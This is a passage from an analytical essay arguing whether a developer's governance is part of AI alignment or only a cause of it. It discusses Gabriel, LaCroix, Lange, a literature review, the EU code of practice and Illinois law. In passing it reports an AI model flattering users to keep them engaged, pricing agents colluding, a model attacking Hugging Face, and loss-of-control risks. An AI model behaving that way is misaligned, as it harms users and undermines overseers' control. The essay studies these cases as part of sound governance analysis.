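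Gabriel and Keeling's account could mean either that a fair process justifies the target or that a model is aligned only if its target came from a fair process. Suppose a city has two housing offices. The first convenes a fair panel of residents, who agree on a set of rules, and installs a model that follows them. The director of the second writes the same rules alone and installs an identical model. If the fair process only justifies the target, both models are aligned, because both follow the rules the panel chose. If it is a condition of alignment, only the first model is aligned.

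In the second case, being aligned would be like being a genuine banknote. A perfect copy with the same paper, ink and serial number would still be counterfeit because the central bank didn't issue it, even though no examination of the two notes could reveal which was genuine. Similarly, examining the two models couldn't reveal which was aligned.

Gabriel's wording favours the first interpretation. He calls principles that come from fair processes "the appropriate target for alignment", and a model can hit or miss a target regardless of how people chose it. According to the abstract of a talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, Gabriel's 2020 account treats alignment as "fundamentally a question of the fairness of the procedure", which is closer to the second interpretation. But that procedure determines which principles AI systems should align with, so a system still has to meet those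 principles.

Gabriel also writes that his account reveals new ways in which AI systems "may cease to be aligned", which might suggest that an unchanged model can lose its alignment. But the version of the summary that names Keeling as co-author uses "fail to be aligned", so the word "cease" is weak evidence. An unchanged model could in any case stop meeting the target simply because a new fair process had replaced the old principles.

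The comparison with banknotes also fails because principles don't lose their value when people copy them. A banknote's origin matters because money would lose its value if anyone could print it, so even a perfect copy can't count. If an applicant asks the second director to justify the rules, the director can answer that a fair panel of the city's residents chose the same ones. The copied rules therefore inherit the justification of the originals.

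If the second office were in another city, its residents could complain that nobody had consulted them. A fair process there might have produced different rules, in which case the director may have given the model the wrong target. If it would have produced the same rules, the residents could still feel wronged at having no say, but their complaint would be about the director's conduct, because the model would be doing what a fair process would have required.

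If it is enough that people *would* choose the principles under fair conditions, no institution has to run a process for choosing them. Rawls devised the veil of ignorance as a thought experiment, so the director could carry it out alone and arrive at a fair target even if the office were badly run.

Making the process a condition still has some merit, because people care about who makes the rules as well as what the rules are. A law passed by a parliament has an authority that the same words lack when a usurper announces them. Such a condition also answers Zagzebski's puzzle about the espresso machine better than most versions of the constitutive claim can, because a fair process gives people who lose a decision a reason to accept it. But we already call this kind of authority legitimacy, and using "alignment" for it too would make it harder to describe a model that follows illegitimate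 rules perfectly, or one that breaks legitimate rules.

### What a fair process leaves out

LaCroix takes the fair-process account to mean that a system may count as aligned if people chose its objectives through an inclusive, transparent and fair procedure, even if they still disagree about values. He objects that agreement on a procedure doesn't remove misspecified goals or unequal information. He also doubts that any real procedure could be completely fair, since some participants will have more power, expertise and information than others.

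For example, even a fair referendum on the policing software wouldn't ensure that it did what residents voted for. They might vote that it should reduce crime without singling out any neighbourhood, but the engineers could still train it on arrests, and the company could still hide the data from the residents.

This is a decisive objection to the view that a fair process is enough for alignment. It doesn't count against the view that a fair process justifies the target, because on that view the software can still miss a target that people chose fairly. LaCroix's objection even depends on separating the process from the software's alignment.

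His point about secrecy applies differently to two cases. If the company hides the principles, it can hardly justify them to the people they affect, so the process is less fair by Gabriel's own standard. If it publishes the principles but hides the training data, the principles may still be well justified, but residents will find it harder to check whether the software follows them.

### The developer as one of four parties

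*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an earlier account by Gabriel and his co-authors, includes the developer more directly. It presents alignment as a relation between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them at another's expense, for example the user or the developer at society's expense. The paper suggests that an intuitive sense of proportion will often be enough to tell when an assistant is misaligned. A developer can therefore presumably earn a reasonable profit from an assistant without making it misaligned.

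According to Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Gabriel and Keeling's 2025 paper has the same four parties. They call it "Type 4 misalignment" when an AI system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. The GPT-4o update that flattered people and kept them coming back is a plausible example.

We can test whether this definition includes governance with a hypothetical shopping assistant that steers people towards shoes that wear out quickly. If its developer owns the shoe brand, this is Type 4 misalignment. If a charity with no stake in the brand runs an identical copy, the advice is just as bad, but it no longer favours the developer, because the charity gains nothing from it. So the diagnosis depends partly on a fact about the developer.

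That fact is about who profits, though, not how the developer makes or checks its decisions. A company might own the brand or have no connection with it, whether it has an excellent safety board or is reckless. The charity's copy still favours the brand's owner over the user, so it remains misaligned, though for a different reason.

Lange comes closer to putting governance into a standard of alignment. He argues that the developer of an assistant that people rely on for months can be a fiduciary, like a trustee. A fiduciary has undertaken to act in the interest of someone who can't easily protect themselves, and controls things that matter to that person. The undertaking need not be in a contract. Lange thinks a developer can make it by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned, and so invites people to rely on it.

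A fiduciary has duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Lange uses these duties to derive standards for how developers optimize for engagement, monitor harm across their users, tell users about important changes and exercise their power to revise the system. A developer can violate these standards without harming anyone. For example, two companies might run identical companion chatbots, but only the first has a firm rule that it will warn users before changing the chatbot's personality. Even before either company changes anything, the first could meet Lange's standards better than the second.

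This doesn't make the second company's chatbot less aligned than the first company's identical one. Lange distinguishes aligning an AI's behaviour with the user's interests from aligning the developer's choices with what the developer owes the user. The second kind of alignment describes the developer's conduct. The duties he describes apply to whoever controls the system, and they don't necessarily apply when people run a copy of an openly available model on their own computers.

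### Racing and rushed testing

Neither LaCroix's definition nor Gabriel and Keeling's would include racing, even on the interpretation that gives institutions the largest role. Rushed testing is a harder case, because testing is one way people learn about a model. Suppose two companies have identical models. One tests its copy for six weeks, while the other, hurrying to beat a rival, stops after two days and so knows less about its model. If unequal information is a form of misalignment, as LaCroix sometimes suggests, the second company's copy is less aligned with what the company wants. Another month of testing would then make it more aligned, even if the company found nothing to fix.

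Even then, the definition would include what the company knows, not how long it spent finding out. A better test that revealed as much in two days would do just as well, and the race would matter only because it led the company to stop testing early.

| Interpretation | Governance it would make part of alignment | Rushed testing |
|---|---|---|
| LaCroix: unequal information lets a problem arise | None | A possible cause of misalignment |
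| LaCroix: unequal information is itself misalignment | Whether principals can inspect and verify the model | Included if it leaves principals knowing less |
| Gabriel and Keeling: a fair process justifies the target | None | A possible cause of misalignment |
| Gabriel and Keeling: a fair process is a condition of alignment | How people chose the model's principles | A possible cause of misalignment |
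| Gabriel and co-authors: a relation between four parties | None, although the developer's interests count | A possible cause of misalignment |

If alignment required a fair process, its definition would include an institution, but perhaps not the one that critics of AI companies have in mind. A company could fully meet this condition by holding an exemplary citizens' panel on its model's principles, and still test the model for only one afternoon to release it before a competitor.

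## What papers on sociotechnical alignment argue

LaCroix's definition and Gabriel and Keeling's both mention institutions, but the reasons they give mostly concern causes, remedies and targets. The same may be true of most sociotechnical arguments, which hold that we must understand AI together with the people, organizations and rules around it. If so, most of them show at most that institutions can cause misalignment. This is hard to check because the word "sociotechnical" covers so much. Edelman and colleagues complain in their paper on full-stack alignment that the sociotechnical approach "admits many possible objectives and priorities".

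### A review of 281 papers

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed research from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on language processing. They define sociotechnical alignment as the challenge of specifying, modelling and evaluating socially desirable AI behaviour. They began with 37,260 entries, published between 2022 and early August 2025, and narrowed them in four steps:

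1. They kept papers that matched at least two of seven keywords: alignment, value, moral, feedback, reinforcement, preferences and sociotechnical. This left 1,089.
2. A program grouped these papers by topic. Dönmez and Falenska removed groups on other subjects, such as medicine and computer code, which left 790.
3. Three master's students read the titles and abstracts and found 497 papers about alignment. They classed 206 as purely technical and 291 as sociotechnical.
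4. Ten of the 291 dealt with more than text, and removing them left 281.

The main text describes all 37,260 entries as abstracts, but according to the appendix only 34,135 of them had an abstract in English. The later totals are the same in both places.

The students also labelled the intended AI behaviour in each paper, using 25 labels. A paper could have several. The most common label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers whose abstracts didn't make the aim clear. Safety came next with 62 papers, followed by personalization (31), culture (30) and factuality (21). Humour, length and law had one paper each.

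Separately, a program sorted the 281 abstracts into ten topics, which Dönmez and Falenska combined into seven ways of framing alignment:

| What alignment involves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning from people's preferences and balancing them | 75 |
| Fitting values, morals and cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping to safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
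| Adapting to individual users | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |

None of the labels or framings concerns how a developer makes or checks its decisions. The closest work in the review is on aligning models with an organization's stated values. For example, a bank might train a chatbot to follow its code of conduct. The bank would set the target, and the chatbot would count as aligned if its answers followed the code.

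Most of these papers therefore probably make neither the causal claim nor the constitutive one. They are about what a model should do and how to train or test it, and most don't discuss developers. So if "most sociotechnical arguments" includes them, it is false that most establish the causal claim. The suspicion is only worth testing on papers that draw a conclusion about institutions and alignment.

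The review doesn't show how those papers divide, because Dönmez and Falenska didn't ask whether institutions cause alignment or are part of it. The students labelled the goal of alignment, but not what was supposed to be aligned. If a paper had argued that the company is part of the system we should assess, they might have labelled it "safety". The keywords also left out "institution", "governance" and "accountability".

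The review also covers only one research community, and Dönmez and Falenska warn that others may think about alignment differently. Even within that community, few people use the word "sociotechnical". The stem "sociotech" appeared in only four abstracts in the archive and in no titles, so the term is mostly the reviewers' description of these papers.

### Three concepts of alignment

Jha and colleagues compared concepts instead of counting papers. They describe three ideals that researchers call alignment, each with its own bearer and target:

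| Concept | Bearer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | AI behaviour that researchers can measure on particular tasks | What the developer intends |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | A moral or social standard from outside |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

These ideals can conflict. If engineers train a model to make fewer false statements, it will spread less misinformation, which serves social judiciousness. Researchers who fear an AI takeover may object that the same training makes the model more capable, and so more dangerous if its goals are bad.

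The concept of social judiciousness matters most to the claim that institutions are part of what alignment means. Under this concept, an AI system is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen harmful social trends. A video recommender could do exactly what its designers want and still be misaligned because it makes users more hostile to one another. According to Jha and colleagues, people who hold this view reject the assumption that the thing that is aligned or misaligned is only a piece of technology.

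Alignment can depend on a system's social setting without depending on how its developer is governed. Suppose two similar towns use identical news recommenders in the same way, and both recommenders divide their towns to the same degree. One developer has an ethics board and the other doesn't. Both recommenders are misaligned if alignment is defined by what a system's outputs do in their setting. The same recommender might count as aligned in a third town, but only because people there used it differently.

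Jha and colleagues mention developers mainly as sources of failure. Developers may overlook some people's values, release a system carelessly, or intend the harm. These are all causes of misalignment, so even the most social of the three concepts doesn't by itself support the claim that institutions are part of what alignment means.

### Seven arguments about institutions

Seven works from economics, philosophy, organization studies and computer science show what writers conclude when they do discuss institutions.

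Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with two imaginary cases. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of its data because he wants it to be fair. The program still makes biased decisions because it infers race from names and addresses. It fails at direct alignment because it doesn't do what its operator wants. Mark builds a recommender to keep people on a social network. It succeeds, and he leaves it running even though it also polarizes them, which is a failure of social alignment.

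In one example, Mark gains from a recommender that polarizes its users, while other people bear the harm, which economists call an externality. Korinek and Balwit conclude that such cases increase the need for governance "to mediate such conflicts" through laws, social norms, markets and technical design. Governance is a remedy here. A law could make Mark change the recommender, but an unchanged copy would polarize the same users no matter who ran it. Korinek and Balwit also want new norms for AI systems themselves, which would help define what the systems should be aligned with.

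In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, Jessica Dai argues that "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise" because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic need to sell products. Both companies trained their chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest, an aim she calls Claude's biggest selling point. During training, people or another AI chose the better of two answers, a process she compares to a focus group. She thinks this produces a chatbot that sounds good, whatever the underlying model has learned.

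On Dai's account, companies are a cause of misalignment because they influence training, and they also set the target for alignment. Her evidence is weaker than her explanation. She thinks the main lines of alignment research suit product development too well for it to be a coincidence. But a company with no interest in sales might also want its model to be honest and harmless, and Dai accepts that the companies might achieve both aims.

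Großmann defends a narrower view in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concluding that "model-level alignment would still not be sufficient for societal safety". One reason is that AI makes it easy to send public offices comments, applications and legal filings. Each assistant might do only what its user legitimately asked, but together they could send more than the staff could read. Großmann wants developers and the affected institutions to respond to such problems together.

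The argument that alignment is insufficient without good institutions depends on defining alignment separately from institutions. If good institutions were part of being aligned, a society of aligned systems would already have them.

In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, Sarkar and Faik use language closer to the constitutive claim. They list "constitutive inputs" to alignment and, in a separate column, the organizational decisions behind them. For example, rankings of a model's answers are an input, while a company's choice of who ranks them is a decision. They aim to reveal the "organizational decisions shaping the constitutive elements of alignment". The word "shaping" describes the decisions as causal influences on those elements.

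Sarkar and Faik's main example is an imaginary university that buys an AI tutor. If the university uses it to replace graduate students who teach, those students lose work and training. The university may avoid that harm by letting them decide when and how to use the tutor. The tutor could be identical in both cases. Sarkar and Faik describe the difference as one of harm and trace it to how the university arranges its teaching.

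Johnson and Verdicchio, whom Jha and colleagues cite to support the view that alignment applies to the whole sociotechnical system, go further and reject "the idea that values can be added to or embedded in AI". They take values to be things that people consider important. If "AI" means a piece of software, values are a different kind of thing and nobody can add them to it. If "AI" means a sociotechnical system, its components are social, as values are.

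A model with no values of its own could still match a target that expresses people's values, just as a wheelchair ramp can serve a town's commitment to access. An inspector can check whether the ramp does so by measuring its slope and width. So even if models have no values, it doesn't follow that only the whole sociotechnical system, including its people and organizations, can be aligned.

The two remaining works use "institution" in an unusual sense. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) is about groups of AI agents. For example, agents that set prices for rival shops may learn to keep prices high together, even if each seemed well behaved when tested alone. As a remedy, the paper proposes a "governance graph", a formal set of rules for who can act, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence.

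Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pricing agent earns 10 by colluding and 7 by competing. If monitors catch 80% of collusion and the fine is 5, colluding earns 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 on average, so competing earns more. This works without retraining the agents, as long as they respond to the fine.

Pierucci and colleagues write that their approach "treats alignment as a question of effective governance of AI agent collectives". They mean governance of the agents, not of the company that made them, so this is not the constitutive claim, though it can sound like it out of context. A recklessly run company could copy the rules exactly, and its agents would face the same fines.

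Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, puts the institution inside a single AI system. Its five modules (exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation) compete for computing resources. The design should penalize the exploration module for reckless exploration, so that "aligned behavior emerges as the lowest-cost strategy for each component".

Chai concludes that this competitive structure "is itself the alignment institution". Even if that is right, the structure is part of the AI system, so two identical systems would have the same modules and costs, whoever built them. Human designers still have to choose the modules, set some of the rules and monitor the result. Those tasks are closer to developer governance, and they work by changing or correcting the system.

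The last column of the table applies the same-model test to each argument:

| Work | Institution it discusses | Role of that institution | Must identical models get different verdicts if only their developers' governance differs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Balwit | Laws, norms and markets | Causes better behaviour and helps set the target | No |
| The Gradient | AI companies | Causes behaviour and sets the target | No |
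| *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* | Public institutions and developers | Protects society in addition to alignment | No |
| *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* | Companies and other organizations | Causes the model and product to turn out one way or another | No |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | The social components of an AI system | Part of the bearer | Only if the bearer includes the developer |
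| Pierucci and colleagues | Rules and penalties for AI agents | Part of the bearer, a group of agents and its rules | No |
| Chai | Boundaries and costs between modules | Part of the AI system itself | No |

### Where the classification is open to dispute

Johnson and Verdicchio are the hardest to classify because their argument is about values, and alignment needn't involve adding values. One reader could leave them out of the count, while another could treat them as the clearest supporters of the constitutive claim, reasoning that if AI is a sociotechnical system, its developer is an obvious component. But that second reader would still need a reason to include the developer's testing rules as well as, say, the system's users.

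Sarkar and Faik's list of constitutive inputs includes some items that look like governance, such as definitions of risk and feedback from the people affected. Being on the list doesn't make these items part of alignment, although a literal reading would suggest it, because the list also includes training data, which is a cause of what the model becomes. Accountability, the aspect of governance that defenders of the constitutive claim usually want, is listed separately, under organizational decisions.

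Großmann's paper, however, prefers a definition from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), which describes value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". If alignment is a process, the people and organizations that carry it out may be part of it. But "alignment" can mean either the work of aligning a system or the relation that the work should produce. Großmann's main argument, that aligned systems can still harm society, concerns the relation.

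The fines for colluding agents could count either as a cause of the agents' behaviour or as part of what is judged aligned or misaligned, depending on whether we are assessing each agent or the group together with its rules. If human staff review the evidence and impose the fines, how well the company manages those staff would also affect how the group behaves over time, as xAI's monitoring team affects the Grok service.

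These disagreements change the count. In four of the seven works (57%), ordinary institutions cause behaviour, set targets or protect society in other ways. If we exclude the two works about rules among agents or modules, which aren't about developers, the count is four of five (80%). Classifying Sarkar and Faik differently could lower either figure.

These four works also arguably fall short of establishing the causal claim. Ted, Mark and the university are imaginary, and Dai relies on a suspicious coincidence. The works explain how institutions could affect alignment, but better evidence that institutions do affect it comes from cases such as the GPT-4o update and OpenAI's findings about the model that attacked Hugging Face. The literature may therefore contain more arguments that assume the causal claim than arguments that support it.

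### How to find out about "most"

These works were chosen because they are relevant or make a useful contrast, and nobody knows how typical they are. They therefore can't show what most papers argue, and adding more works chosen the same way wouldn't change that. Even a small random sample, however, could be fairly good evidence. For example, if half of all relevant papers argued for the constitutive claim, the chance of finding at most one such paper among seven drawn at random would be 8/128, or about 6%.

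Jha and colleagues argue that researchers need to clarify their concepts before they can count anything useful. The five roles and the same-model test could supply the concepts for a survey, which might work as follows:

1. Collect papers from several fields, including computer science, philosophy, law, economics and organization studies. Search for "alignment" together with words such as "institution", "governance", "incentive" and "accountability".
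2. Remove papers that draw no conclusion about how institutions are related to alignment, and count how many there are.
3. Draw 200 of the rest at random.
4. Have two people read each argument in full, without seeing each other's answers. They should record the bearer, the target, whose governance the paper discusses, and the role it gives that governance.
5. Apply the same-model test to the conclusion. If the verdict must change, record whether the paper argues for this or only uses wording that suggests it.
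6. Publish the passages behind each answer, so that others can challenge it.

With a sample of 200 papers, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. If 60% of them supported only the causal claim, the true figure would probably be between 53% and 67%, which would justify saying "most". If only 52% did, the true figure could be above or below half.

The readers would often disagree. Dönmez and Falenska used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between their students, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The average kappa for whether a paper had a social focus was 0.57 in the first round and 0.73 after the students discussed their disagreements. Deciding whether a company is a cause of alignment or part of it is probably harder, so the survey should report how the result changes when each disputed paper is classified the other way.

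The surveyors could also give the authors the same-model test. Some would probably say they never meant to imply that governance alone could change the verdict. Others might say that it could, and explain what the governance adds.

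## The EU code of practice and the case for a wider definition

Some defenders of the constitutive claim could answer the same-model test by arguing that a wider definition of "alignment" would do good, whatever the word means now. If it covers only models, a developer can report success without anyone examining how the company is run, and money and attention go to the models. On this argument from neglect, researchers should include developer governance in the definition because companies would then have to behave better to claim alignment.

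### How a narrow word might protect developers

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) supplies most of the argument's premises. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on people's preferences instead. On their account, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because Anthropic claimed that Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles, is value-aligned. Nobody independent had evaluated Anthropic's approach, but governments accepted the claim as enough to show that the models complied with the law. Meanwhile, the UK government is putting £15 million into alignment research.

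Smart and colleagues add that the field's technical focus, along with its talk of misaligned AI as a danger to human survival, helps "those who are developing and deploying AI systems to evade accountability". For example, if a company cuts its testing and its chatbot then gives dangerous advice, calling the chatbot misaligned draws attention to the machine and away from the decision to cut testing. More alignment research, perhaps by the same company, then looks like the obvious remedy.

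A wider definition would block that move. A company that silenced its safety staff couldn't call any of its models aligned, however well they behaved. The label "organic" works this way. Two tomatoes can be chemically identical although only one is organic, because the label covers how the farmer grew them. Many shoppers care about that, so the label gives farmers a reason to change their methods. Someone who wants "aligned" to give AI companies a similar reason can accept different verdicts on two identical models, since that is the purpose of the change.

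Smart and colleagues don't go this far. They want researchers to say what they mean by values and to learn from philosophy and the social sciences. Their study measured how papers treat values, so it can't show that a wider definition would redirect any money. The British grant shows that governments pay for alignment research, but not that they would otherwise have spent the money on overseeing companies. Smart and colleagues cite earlier work by Kris Shrishak, one of the co-authors, as their source for the Parliament's decision.

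Großmann shares the worry about neglect but would keep the definition of alignment narrow. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand that AI development stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something people can finish once and for all. Waiting for a solution that may never come, Großmann argues, delays measures society already needs. The neglect comes from believing that aligned models would be enough, and people can give up that belief without redefining alignment. Großmann also warns that if any harmful outcome counts as misalignment, the term becomes "a catch-all explanation for failure". Counting every governance failure as misalignment would carry a similar risk.

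### Where the EU code puts misalignment

If the argument from neglect is right, rules that define alignment narrowly should tend to leave out the company. The European Union's rules are a useful test. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks, and a code of practice describes how to meet those duties. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk". Such risks include a model helping someone carry out a biological attack, or people losing the ability to shut a model down.

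Companies that sign the code, its signatories, have to look for the sources of such risks. An appendix groups the sources under model capabilities, model propensities, and a third heading for affordances (such as access to tools) and everything else. Propensities are "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". The first two on the list are:

- "misalignment with human intent"
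- "misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights)"

The same list includes discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and collusion with other AI systems. The appendix's description of loss of control adds that "such risks may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values". In the code, misalignment is therefore a tendency of the model that can lead to disaster.

The code doesn't specify whose intent or values count, and its glossary defines deception but not misalignment. Signatories partly fill this gap. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse and what its system prompt is. This sets a target in advance, but the developer chooses it, and a model could meet it while disregarding people's rights.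 The second entry on the list is therefore still needed.

The thing being judged can include more than the trained model. According to the glossary, versions of a model may differ in their tools or in their safety and security measures, so a version with a filter can be judged differently from one without. The glossary gives no example of two versions that differ only in how the company is run.

### Where the code puts governance

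The chapter covers governance separately, mainly in Commitment 8. Signatories commit to "defining clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models", to giving enough resources to the people responsible, and to "promoting a healthy risk culture".

The details are fairly demanding. A large company can meet the first part by taking four steps:

1. A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
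2. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks those activities create.
3. Another executive, who doesn't run research or products, supports and monitors this work.
4. An internal audit team, with outside help where appropriate, checks for the board that the arrangements are adequate.

The resources include staff, money, information and computing power. Signs of a healthy culture include staff being able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. Another sign is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities.

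The glossary classes Commitment 8 among the "governance mitigations", together with the commitments on safety frameworks, model reports, incident reporting and documentation. In this scheme, misalignment is a source of risk and governance is a way of reducing risk, which is consistent with the causal claim.

The third heading in the code's list of risk sources also covers some company decisions, including the way a company releases a model, the amount of human oversight the model has, and weak security. Samwald and colleagues therefore recognized that a developer's conduct can create risk, but they didn't classify that conduct as misalignment.

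Suppose two signatories have identical models, but one has put nobody in charge of risk and punishes staff who complain. That company breaks Commitment 8, but both models get the same results on tests for misalignment. The badly run company may still pose more overall risk, because it may also supervise and protect its model less well. Signatories have to judge whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable before they proceed, and they can consider both the model and the company when they do. Because the code already has the wide concept of "acceptable systemic risk", its definition of misalignment can stay narrow.

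The code also requires signatories to cover both kinds of failure when they report a serious incident. They must analyse the model's outputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". Governance is one of those mitigations, so a full report on an attack like the one on Hugging Face would cover the agents and the staff who let a test continue, whom METR's investigation left out.

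The code does not settle what alignment is, because its drafters were writing rules for companies, not analysing a concept. But it clearly shows that regulators can pay attention to companies even when the word "alignment" does not cover them.

### What the EU can enforce

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. According to that chapter's first objective, even following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

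The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million and says the Commission can restrict access to a model. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

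The office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One group of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the models itself.

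Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission was therefore asking about the companies' conduct as well as the models' behaviour.

The same newsletter describes an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the law's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like test results. If they are right, a company's conduct could go unexamined even though the rules cover it. The cause would be a shortage of inspectors, which a new definition of alignment wouldn't fix.

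### An audit of the developer in Illinois

Illinois goes further on outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the annual audit applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

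Developers must also publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. Similar laws in California and New York don't require the audit.

A compliance audit checks the developer's conduct rather than the model's behavior. A developer could follow all its published procedures and still produce a model that deceives people, because the procedures missed the fault. It could also fail an audit for not reporting an incident, even though its latest model behaves well. Like the EU code, the Illinois law provides for checks on the company but does not treat the results as part of the model's alignment.

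### Would a wider word help the public?

Separate duties are useful because faults in a model and faults in its developer need different remedies. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a single verdict would not have shown whether the fault lay in the model or its developer.

Defenders of the wider definition can fairly reply that hardly anyone outside the industry will read Commitment 8. Even if regulators keep the two sets of duties separate, most people will hear that a model is "aligned" and take this as an assurance about the whole business, much as governments apparently took it as an assurance about the law.

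But a wider definition would make the assurance cover more without making it easier to check. Smart and colleagues fault the Parliament's choice for relying on a claim that nobody independent had evaluated. If "aligned" had also meant "well governed", Anthropic could have made the larger claim, and the Parliament could have accepted it just as readily. The organic label works because the law sets a standard for it and inspectors visit farms. AI companies could face similar inspections, but buyers could use the published findings however "aligned" was defined.

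The organic label also doesn't change what other words mean, so a shopper worried about pesticide can still ask how much is on a particular tomato. If "aligned" came to include the developer's conduct, companies would probably start advertising with whatever new word researchers adopted for a model that meets its target.

The wide definition would still have one advantage, in that a badly run company would lose the attractive label "aligned". This matters only if someone enforces the definition, and even then the company could call its model "safe" or "responsible" instead.

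### Naming the bearer each time

A compromise is to name the bearer whenever the word might mislead. People could speak of an aligned model, a trustworthy developer and a safe deployment, and ask for separate evidence of each:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| This model is aligned with its published principles | Tests of the version that people will use | Retrain the model, or change its instructions or filters |
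| This developer is trustworthy | Audits, incident reports and protected complaints from staff | Change who is responsible, their incentives or their resources |
| This deployment is safe | Trials with real users and tools, and monitoring afterwards | Restrict access, add human checks or withdraw the service |

The first claim also names a target that people can test, whereas "human values" would be too vague.

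The Parliament could have used these distinctions when it chose a model for its archives. It could have asked who had tested the model against Anthropic's principles, who had checked that Anthropic followed its own safety policy, and how often the archive service gave wrong answers in a trial. A good answer to one question would not have settled the other two. The legal question would also have needed its own answer, because a model can follow its developer's principles and still break data protection law.

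Naming the bearer also prevents the opposite mistake of taking good governance as proof of a good model. Morrison Foerster first refers to "audits of frontier AI models" and later says, more precisely, that developers undergo the audits. A reader who noticed only the first phrase might think an auditor had certified the model.

A separate standard for developer conduct would give defenders of the wide definition much of what they want, since a company couldn't meet it by pointing to its model's test scores. Defenders would have to give up the claim that poor conduct makes an otherwise unchanged model misaligned, but neither the EU nor Illinois needed that claim to regulate developers' conduct.

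The compromise depends on people using the longer phrases, and companies have little reason to. "Our AI is aligned" is shorter and sounds better than a sentence that says which model version is meant, what it is aligned with and who checked. Government buyers are in the best position to insist on these details, because they can refuse to accept the word "aligned" in a bid without them.
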